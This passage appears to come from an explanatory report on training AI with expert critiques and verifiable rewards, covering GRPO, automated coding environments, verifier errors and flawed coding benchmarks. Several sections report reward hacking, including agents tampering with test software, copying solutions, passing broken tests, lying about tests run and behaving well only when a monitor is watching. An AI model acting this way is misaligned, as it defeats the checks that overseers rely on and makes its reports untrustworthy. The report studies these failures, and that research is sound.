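Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's gradings, with updates at fixed intervals, was much more effective. When Ye and Benton used 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 more in each round, Qwen3-8B recovered around 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer gradings than direct training. With 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more in each round, it recovered the full gap with 3 times fewer. Haiku 4.5 recovered the full gap with 10 times fewer.

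The first batch cannot be very small, because fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small number of gradings initially made it agree less with the expert.

### The price of recovering the gap

At $37 per grading by a human expert, 100,000 gradings would cost $3.7 million, but the roughly 3,000 in the rubric run on stories would cost only $111,000. That run used about one-fiftieth as many gradings as direct training, so direct training on stories must have used about 150,000. The other counts below are calculated from the reported savings in the same way.

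| Method, on stories | Gap recovered | Expert gradings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric in the proxy's prompt | up to 35% | 3,000 | $111,000 |
| Fine-tuned proxy, small batches | about 80% | 7,500 | $278,000 |
| Fine-tuned proxy, large batches | 100% | 50,000 | $1.85 million |
| Direct training on expert scores | 100% by definition | 150,000 | $5.55 million |

Moving from the rubric to small-batch fine-tuning adds about $167,000 and recovers another 45% of the gap. Recovering the last 20% costs nearly $1.6 million more. Ye and Benton think the small-batch runs fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. Better settings might fix this, so the last 20% may not always cost so much.

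They also provide direct evidence that labels go stale. They retrained the original Qwen3-8B separately against the proxy from each round. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's outputs, did not. The later proxies had also seen more gradings in total, so the test does not separate the effect of newer gradings from the effect of more gradings. But all the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs similar to the original policy's. The later ones did better only after several hundred training steps, which suggests that they had mainly gained experience with the newer kinds of output.

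### Why scores alone failed sooner

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict only the expert's scores, using as many gradings as in the large-batch run. The policy over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

A score does not include the reason for it. If a story gets 60 because its plot makes no sense, the proxy may instead learn to penalize another feature common in low-scoring stories, such as a stock opening line. The policy can then remove the opening line without fixing the plot. A critique that identifies the plot as the problem makes this mistake less likely.

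Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use two imagined critiques to show how scores can lose information. One describes a response as correct but redundant, the other as compact but full of typos, and both might become a score of 0.8. The researchers propose training the policy on responses paired with the feedback each received, then asking it for responses that would earn favourable feedback. In their early experiments, this matched or beat strong methods that use scores.

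Missing information may be only part of the reason the score-only proxy failed. It output a number directly, while the proxies trained on critiques wrote an assessment before giving a score. Writing out the reasons could itself make a judge harder to fool.

The method worked equally well without the expert's scores. In another version, Ye and Benton showed the proxy only the expert's critique of an output, had it write its own grading, and fine-tuned it on gradings that did not mention the critique. This again recovered about 80% of the gap.

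### Critiques of an agent's steps

Critiques can also help with credit assignment for agents. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an expert model marked every step of an agent's trajectories as right or wrong. For each wrong step, the expert explained the mistake and gave a better action. The training data kept the mistake, followed by a message that the step was wrong, and the agent learned to produce the explanation and then the correction. Once deployed, the agent acts without any critique.

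They tested four small and medium-sized models on airline and retail customer service and on a simulated online shop. Training on critiques and corrections beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of model and setting, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The average advantage falls to 5.6 points without one model's result in the shop, where its success rate was 59% with critiques and corrections and 32% with corrected actions alone.

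Agents that learned to produce only the critique scored 5 points higher on average than agents that learned only the correction from the same mistakes. A critique such as "check the refund policy before cancelling" can apply to many later conversations, whereas a corrected tool call fits only one.

New trajectories again helped in some settings. A second round of critiques added 5.3 points on average in the online shop. In customer service, two of the models improved a little and the other two got worse.

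Song and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers, reads a critique and tries again. One of their methods trains the model to give the improved answer at the first attempt. Another trains it to predict the critique. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on rewards alone solved 37% of a set of logic puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 80% under the first method and 88% under the second. The gains were smaller in mathematics. On one benchmark, the model scored 53% with rewards alone, 55% with the first method and 57% with the second.

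Putting the critique into the conversation during training did not by itself improve first attempts at the logic puzzles. The model learned to use critiques, but not to answer better without them. When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a bare statement that the answer was right or wrong, training the model on its improved answers worked less well, so the content of the critique mattered.

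### Whether human experts would save as much

Ye and Benton, Zeng and colleagues, and Song and colleagues all used critiques written by language models. A model can write a long critique for almost the same cost as a short one, but a person needs more time. Suppose an expert takes 20 minutes to score a story, or an hour to score it and write a useful critique. Direct training on scores still costs $5.55 million. The small-batch run now costs $833,000, so its saving falls from a factor of 20 to less than 7. The large-batch run costs as much as direct training and saves nothing.

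Training would also have to wait for grading. Each small-batch round needs 1,500 new gradings. At 20 minutes each, that is 500 hours of work, which 25 experts could finish in half a week. A large-batch round of 10,000 would take the same team more than three weeks. During that time, the developer must either pause training or continue it against an increasingly outdated proxy.

The model experts were also unusually uniform. Claude Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100, but every critique came from the same model and followed the same instructions. A team of writers would have different tastes, and a proxy trained on their critiques would have to reconcile them. In the research setting, the policy and the expert were both Anthropic models, which may have made the expert's judgement easier to imitate. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two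 tasks, so their results cannot separate this effect from that of Haiku 4.5's greater ability.

Human experts could also have trouble matching the critics used for agents. Zeng and colleagues gave their critic information the agent never saw, including the correct actions and the grading criteria. When the critic didn't have this information, the trained agents' success rate in customer service fell by 7.5 points on average. An expert reviewing real work often doesn't have the correct answers, and a task that comes with them may not need an expert. But a lawyer or scientist may know things that no model does, so one of their critiques could be more useful than these experiments suggest.

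The savings Ye and Benton report are also for grading outputs of about 1,000 words. If each grading instead required 1.7 hours to review a computer-use trajectory, the 7,500 gradings in the small-batch run would cost $1.4 million.

The same expert supplied the critiques and measured the improvement, so a policy that had learned to exploit the expert's blind spots would have counted as a success. To detect this with human experts, a developer would have to pay other experts who had no part in the training to judge the final outputs.

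## How verifiable rewards work, what they cost and how they fail

For some tasks, a program can grade the work instead of an expert. It compares a mathematics answer with the known solution, or runs tests on code, and returns a verifiable reward. Each check costs almost nothing, so developers can score every attempt the policy makes, including its latest ones. Most of the expense is in building tasks that a program can check.

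### One training step

A common way to train on these rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in a paper on mathematics. One step works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. The verifier checks each answer and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The training program converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than its group.
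4. It then changes the policy's weights so that every token of an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative one less likely.

For pass-or-fail rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

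Suppose two of the eight answers pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each passing answer then has an advantage of $0.75/0.43 = +1.73$, and each failing answer has one of $-0.25/0.43 = -0.58$. The advantages of the two passing answers add up to the same size as those of the six failing answers, with the opposite sign. *OR Else* (2026) notes that these numbers depend on the formula used for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and -0.54.

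If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Developers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the policy still learns nothing from the group.

How useful a task is for training depends on how often the policy solves it. A group of answers is uninformative if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight are uninformative, but only 27% of groups of 64 are. In early 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training tasks. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping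 a task once the policy solves it about 70% of the time.

Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to problems the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. A single pass among eight answers has an advantage of +2.65, and a single failure has one of -2.65. With the division, a problem with one pass in eight has 66% as much influence on the policy as a problem with four passes, compared with 44% without it.

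GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probability of each token, and it usually keeps the KL penalty from RLHF.

### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). The Allen Institute team kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Half of their 29,946 prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that a program could check.

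The team trained with an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO needs a second network, the value model, to predict the reward an answer will get. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which avoids training and storing that network but requires many answers to each prompt.

The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and its average over all the benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model's average rose from 75.9 to 76.0. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, trained for 46 hours on 256 GPUs, which would cost about $24,000 at the $2 per GPU hour assumed earlier.

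Over-optimisation occurred even with an exact check, because a correctly measured mathematics score is still only a proxy for the quality of a general assistant. Some of the 8-billion-parameter runs reached 89.4% on grade-school mathematics but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. With a weaker KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score usually fell.

DeepSeek relied on the method much more heavily. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without demonstrations. The rewards came from rules that checked whether the answer was correct and followed the required format. R1-Zero learned to reason, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For the full R1, DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement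 learning and added a reward for keeping to one language. It used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last stage.

Even a program that checks mathematics answers needs careful design. For its evaluations, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one that finds the final answer in a marked box, rounds numbers where necessary and uses algebra software to decide whether two expressions are equal. The Tülu 3 team found that models often gave answers in an unexpected format. Looking for the answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised measured scores by up to 10 points, because the stricter program had been rejecting correct answers.

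Training with verifiable rewards can also have side effects. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists declining to answer less often, expressing confidence that doesn't match accuracy, and following instructions less closely. The first makes sense if a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score 0, because guessing can then only raise the model's score.

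### From pull request to test script

A mathematics task needs only a problem and its answer, but a coding task also needs a working copy of the software and tests that distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) released 64,689 reported issues from Python projects without a working environment and only 2,438 tasks with one.

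Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe how Alibaba's Qwen Team and Zhejiang University automated this work. They started from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared software project. A useful one contains a bug fix and tests for it, and links to an issue that describes the bug. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. **Select.** The team collected about 33.3 million pull requests made on the code-hosting site GitHub between 2021 and 2025. They removed very large changes and those without tests, and gave priority to those linked to an issue. About a million remained.
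2. **Split.** A language model separates each change into the fix and the tests. The issue becomes the agent's instructions.
3. **Build.** A second agent, the builder, takes the unfixed software, adds the tests and installs whatever the software needs to run. The result is a container, a self-contained package that runs the same way on any machine.
4. **Write the check.** The builder writes a script that runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail. If the original tests have no simple way to run, it writes new ones.
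5. **Validate.** The pipeline runs the script on both versions of the software. The script must fail on the unfixed version and pass on the fixed one. Otherwise the builder sees what went wrong and tries again.

On pull requests set aside for testing, the repeated attempts raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

A script can meet the last condition without testing anything, for example by searching the source code for the wording of the fix instead of running the program. The team therefore had a language model inspect each script and reject those that took such shortcuts. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, scripts by Claude Opus 4.5 told the two versions apart 85% of the time, but only 77.8% of builds also passed the inspection. A smaller model that the team trained to keep costs down scored 82.5% and 78.4% on the same two measures. Its success rate was only 57.5% on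 software written in C and C++.

The pipeline produced 717,122 environments from pull requests with linked issues. It produced another 90,571 from pull requests without linked issues, using their titles and descriptions as the instructions. The total of 807,693 is about 2.4% of the pull requests collected. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) obtained 100,000 verified tasks from 6 million pull requests, or 1.7%.

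This approach is cheap partly because programmers had already written the fixes and tests for their own projects, so the AI developer pays only to convert them into tasks. In fields without such an archive, someone has to write the tasks.

### What environments and tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a commissioned task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Two founders of environment companies said independently that exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

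An agent that learns to use websites or office software also needs an environment to practise in. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, a replica of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good replica of a complex product, such as the messaging service Slack, costs around $300,000. One replica can support hundreds of tasks. A $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each.

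The cost per verdict depends most on how often a task is reused. Suppose a task costs $1,000 and a developer uses it in five training runs, with 64 attempts in each. The developer gets 320 verdicts for about $3 each, excluding computing costs. That is more than the cost of a crowd worker's comparison of two short answers, but about a twelfth of the $37 cost of a 20-minute expert review. The cost per verdict also falls with each further run, unlike the cost of expert review, until the policy solves the task so often that the groups of attempts are no longer informative.

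Computing for the attempts can cost more than the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate it as

$$64 \text{ attempts} \times 500{,}000 \text{ tokens} \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} = \$480$$

per task per run, or $2,400 over five runs. They conclude that developers should spend a few thousand dollars on each task, since a bad one wastes the computing. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it benefits if developers agree. They also use the retail price of xAI's Grok 4, which may be well above what a developer pays to run its own model. And the 500,000 tokens were a forecast for a year ahead. At the 100,000 tokens they considered typical in August 2025, the cost is $96 a run.

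In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

Several interviewees said their main constraint was managing experts and checking their work as the number of tasks grew, which money doesn't solve. They found experts easily enough. One worried about contractors who let language models write the tasks. Interviewees also said resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it took many rounds of revision.

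### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, it passes a wrong solution, and in a false negative, it fails a correct one. Let $a$ be the probability that a wrong solution passes and $b$ the probability that a correct one fails. If the policy's true success rate is $p$, its expected reward is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

With $a = 5\%$ and $b = 20\%$, this is $0.05 + 0.75p$. A policy whose true success rate rises from 20% to 60% appears to improve from 20% to 50%. The errors shrink the signal by a quarter, but reward still rises with true success, and more attempts can make up for the lost precision. The signal disappears only when $a + b$ reaches 1.

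Hard tasks are more vulnerable to verifier errors. If the policy succeeds in 2% of attempts, the same verifier rewards correct solutions in 1.6% of attempts and wrong ones in 4.9%, so three quarters of the solutions it rewards are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the wrong solutions reinforce no particular habit, and the correct ones still have a consistent effect over many groups.

The formula treats $a$ as fixed, which is reasonable only if the verifier's errors are random. If one recognisable kind of wrong solution always passes, the policy can learn to produce it more often, and $a$ rises during training. Suppose a policy solves 40% of tasks correctly and the verifier is otherwise perfect. If the policy starts submitting that kind of wrong solution on half its attempts, its pass rate rises from 40% to 70%, while its true success rate falls from 40% to 20%.

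Systematic false negatives can train the policy to cheat. If a test rejects every honest solution, usually all the attempts fail, the advantages are zero, and the developer wastes only the compute. But if one attempt in a group of eight passes by finding an exploit, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven honest attempts get negative advantages, so training makes the exploit more likely.

### Tests that do not match the instructions

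The validation in SWE-Universe shows only that a script can tell one particular fix from the original bug. It does not show that the script would accept a different correct fix, or that the instructions contain what the tests require. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describe some instructions that are only a few words long or refer to private discussions. They also describe tests that check a feature the instructions never mention, or that require the original programmer's spelling mistake.

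To find these tasks, the team built a quality judge, an agent that explores the container, reads the tests and runs commands. It checks whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The team compared its verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Across several versions, the judge scored 91 to 95% on clarity but only 75 to 81% on whether the tests matched.

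The second question is harder because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover. A version given worked examples and the original human fix scored highest.

An internal Qwen model still did better on two coding benchmarks after reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks than after training on the unfiltered tasks, and about equally well on a third. The team also found that defective tasks were much more common among those their model never solved. Developers who assume that a task with a zero success rate is merely difficult may therefore keep defective tasks.

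### Solutions that pass by a shortcut

Even tests that match the instructions cannot rule out the copying and tampering described earlier. Before training, the Qwen Team removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. They then reviewed a Qwen-Turbo model's recorded actions to see which shortcuts remained.

Overall, 60% of attempts passed. The pass rate was only 41% when the agent had tampered with the testing software, but agents may tamper mainly when they are stuck, so this doesn't show that tampering lowered the rate. When the agent had retrieved a copy of the solution, the pass rate was 72%. Agents did this in only 4.3% of attempts, but reinforcement learning could make it more common, because it makes successful behaviour more frequent.

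The team then added a monitor to the training of another version of Qwen-Turbo. It read the log of each attempt, looked for known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. At intervals, a reviewing agent examined new attempts and added any recurring shortcut to the monitor's list. These are the average results on three variants of SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software issues:

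| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor scored nearly 8 points higher on the tests. Its pass rate stayed high late in training, but its share of clean solutions dropped sharply.

But a solution counted as "clean" if the monitor did not flag it, and the same monitor had shaped the training. If the policy had learned a shortcut missing from the list, its solutions would have counted as clean. The reviewing agent makes this less likely, though a separate check by people would be stronger evidence. Still, the known shortcuts were not necessary for success, because the monitored model passed nearly as many tasks while rarely using them.

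### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

The best evidence on how often tests are wrong comes from benchmarks, because people have examined them more closely than training tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three software engineers had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems (27.6%), which were those its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of the 138.

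They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the instructions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another, the tests cover three issues that the original programmer fixed together, but the description covers only one of them.

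The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, not to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The audit did not cover 362 of the 500, so the true share may be higher.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized a required parameter from the software's release notes. Memorizing such details lets a model pass a faulty test that an equally capable programmer would fail without them.

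In the February post, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the tasks. Agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. It did not review the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so these counts exclude any faults the filter missed.

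Models can pass many of the broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so it must pass at least 105 broken ones. About 69 of those passes could be on tasks whose tests miss part of the requested feature, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. At least 36 passes must then be on tasks with other faults, where the model may have guessed, remembered or found what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

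Training tasks come from the same kind of source and usually get less human attention. Having three experts each spend 20 minutes on each of the 807,693 SWE-Universe environments would cost about $90 million at $111 an hour. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 were still flawed.

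## Why many tasks have no verifiable reward

Programmers can usually repair a faulty coding task because they broadly agree on what it means to fix a bug. But a developer would not know what test to write for an essay or moral advice.

### The asymmetry of verification

Verifiable rewards work best when checking a solution takes much less effort than finding one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an example, since a puzzle takes a long time to solve but a finished grid is easy to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

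Once somebody has written an answer key or a good set of tests, each further check is quick, which is why a $1,000 coding task came to only about $3 per verdict in the earlier example. But this preparation helps only if somebody can say in advance what will count as a good solution.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is well suited to training if it has five properties:

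- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. As evidence, he notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that models have so far solved them. But researchers prefer benchmarks that are easy to score, as Wei also observes, so this record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

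### What prevents a check

Suppose a user asks for an essay on whether cities should ban cars. Good answers could defend opposite conclusions in different styles, so a program has no reference answer to compare them with. *Writing-Zero* (2025) notes that developers still mostly use reward models trained on preferences for tasks like this. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that models optimised without a verifier tend to write fluent but low-quality text.

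Other tasks lack a verifiable reward because the request is ambiguous. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of holiday photographs, one person may want it to delete near-duplicates and another may strongly object. The right reward depends on the request $x$, the result $y$ and the user's intention $u$, but a program has access only to $x$ and $y$. It would therefore give the same reward for two users who send the same request and receive the same folder, even if only one of them is satisfied.

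A user who asks for a business plan may have a clear goal, but the result takes years and depends on the market, the staff and luck. Suppose 20% of businesses succeed with ordinary plans and 25% would succeed with better ones. To detect that difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a developer would have to follow about 1,100 businesses with each kind of plan. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same task, but a developer can't start the same company several times in the same market.

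In medicine, trying out wrong answers is also dangerous. Failed attempts at a mathematics problem waste only computation, but if a model were learning when to give blood thinners to patients with a recent bleed, its failures could kill people. Past medical records are safer to learn from, but they show only what happened under the treatment the doctor chose. Doctors tend to give stronger treatments to sicker patients, which can make a good treatment look harmful.

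Checking a research plan can be as hard as doing the research. To find out whether a plan proposes the best first experiment, somebody has to run that experiment and the main alternatives. Ye and Benton trained a model to write such plans using grades from a stronger language model instead of a human expert. These grades measure only how promising a plan looks to the grader.

Moral advice may have no agreed standard. Suppose a woman asks whether she should move home to care for her father, who would rather she didn't. Well-informed people may give her opposite advice because they weigh duty and independence differently. If 60% of raters favour moving and 40% favour staying away, a policy trained only to maximise average reward will advise moving every time. The KL penalty softens this effect, but collecting more ratings doesn't, because the raters disagree about values rather than making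 mistakes.

Money helps with some of these problems more than others. A developer can pay more experts to read research plans, or wait for more businesses to succeed or fail, but spending more cannot make people agree about what a daughter owes her father.

### Where checking has become harder than doing

Wei gives software as one example of work that is easy to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. The Qwen Team seems to contradict this in *The Verification Horizon*, which claims that coding agents can now generate a solution more easily than developers can verify one.

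The two claims concern different checks. The layperson can see that photographs load, but not whether the site leaks passwords, breaks under heavy use or will be hard to maintain. The Qwen Team asks whether the code does everything the user intended. Agents have made producing code much faster, but a careful human review still takes about as long as it did.

Wei's asymmetry therefore holds when someone has set the standard beforehand and the check covers it. Competition mathematics and small functions with thorough tests meet both conditions. So do the problems given to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking. One of these problems is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. The Qwen Team's claim better fits open-ended work, such as building a whole application from a short description.

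The Qwen Team also cite Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing which implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This offers limited support for their claim, because engineers can still verify many particular programs. In practice, engineers more often have difficulty knowing which properties to verify.

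### Passing tests and acceptable code

Many tasks are partly verifiable, and code shows how much the unverified part can matter. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent passed the programmers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

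METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged none of them ready to merge into the project. Four had passed the tests. The agent had written inadequate tests of its own for all four, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the central feature correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring each one up to standard.

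Four submissions are too few to establish a rate. Even if half of all passing submissions were acceptable, a reviewer would reject all four about 6% of the time. The reviewers also didn't maintain the projects.

METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI submissions for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The submissions came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which submissions came from people. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had already accepted all of them.

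To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

Of the 296 submissions, 265 had passed the tests, or 56% of the 475 combinations of model and issue. Subtracting the unadjusted gap leaves about 21%, so the maintainers approved somewhat under 40% of the submissions that passed, a little more than half their approval rate for human fixes.

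Some of the rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover. Others were for code that broke something else or failed to solve the problem, which better tests might have caught. So only part of the gap reflects qualities that are hard to verify. The tests less often failed valid fixes. When maintainers reviewed 31 submissions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, they found a valid fix for only one issue.

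The agents had one attempt, while a human programmer normally revises code after a reviewer's comments. METR does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable work, and better instructions might have closed much of the gap. The newest model in the study is about a year old.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. The benchmark is meant to measure the rest of the maintainers' standard. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. At $111 an hour, that time would cost at least $4,440 a task, more than twice the top of the usual range for a commissioned training task.

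In one of the tasks, the agent has to send every warning message through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but the code still fails the criteria because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places.

Programs can check some of this standard. Lu and colleagues run the agent's own tests on the unfixed software, where a meaningful test should fail. They also limit which files the agent may change, to catch needless edits. They use a language model to judge readability and design.

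Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the benchmark's 100 main tasks in June. In October, the results site LLM Reference listed a score of 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a revised version. The scores are not strictly comparable because the revision gives zero to runs caught consulting sources that contain the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Even so, models seem to be improving on the maintainers' standard too, though the scores are not enough to tell whether this comes from training on tests alone or on criteria like these.

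### Honesty, users' choices and unobserved behaviour

A maintainer can judge code by looking at the finished work. But two agents can behave very differently and still deliver the same correct file, and a check of that file gives them the same reward.

Suppose an agent reports that it ran all the tests when it ran only one, and the code happens to be correct. A program could catch this lie by comparing the report with the log. It would have more trouble catching a false account of why the agent chose one design over another, since the log may not contain the real reason.

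One part of honesty does have an exact check. Suppose a model states a probability $c$ that its answer is right, and training gives it a reward of $1-(c-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is actually right with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when $c = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.09 on average by claiming to be certain. The method requires a known $z$, so it can train honest confidence about mathematics answers but cannot directly check confidence about a business plan.

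A program can only partly check whether an agent respects a user's choices. If a user tells the agent to keep an old software library, a program can confirm that the library is still there. But if the user never mentioned the library, an agent that replaces it with a faster one may pass every test. Whether the agent should have asked first depends on how much the user cares about the library, which the tests don't measure.

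Restraint when nobody is watching is even harder to verify, because every check is a form of observation. If a policy can tell when a monitor is running, it can follow the rules only then and earn the same reward as a policy that always follows them. Training can't distinguish the two because unmonitored cases aren't scored. For example, the sharp fall in detected shortcuts under the Qwen Team's monitor does not show what the model would do if it could tell that no monitor was present. Developers can stage situations in which an agent appears to be unobserved, but these are informative only if the agent doesn't recognise the staging.

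### Whether the gains carry over

The shortage of verifiers would matter less if training on mathematics also made models better at everything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems in two ways. One was GRPO, with correct answers as the reward. The other was supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model. These are the scores, in per cent, with the fine-tuned model shown in the version that learned from long reasoning:

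| Benchmark | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Recognising made-up statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |

Both methods made the model much better at mathematics, but fine-tuning badly damaged its other skills. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities much less than fine-tuning did, which may explain why it did less harm. HaluEval questions normally call for a yes or a no, so a score of 2.3% probably reflects wrongly formatted answers as well as lost ability.

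The benefits of reinforcement learning outside reasoning were uneven. To measure transfer, Huan and colleagues calculated each benchmark's gain as a fraction of the base model's score, then averaged these gains. Nearly nine-tenths of the average gain on the last four benchmarks comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10%. Instruction following hardly changed and did not decline, although the position paper on hidden costs had warned that it might. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can score, so the results provide little evidence about essays or advice.

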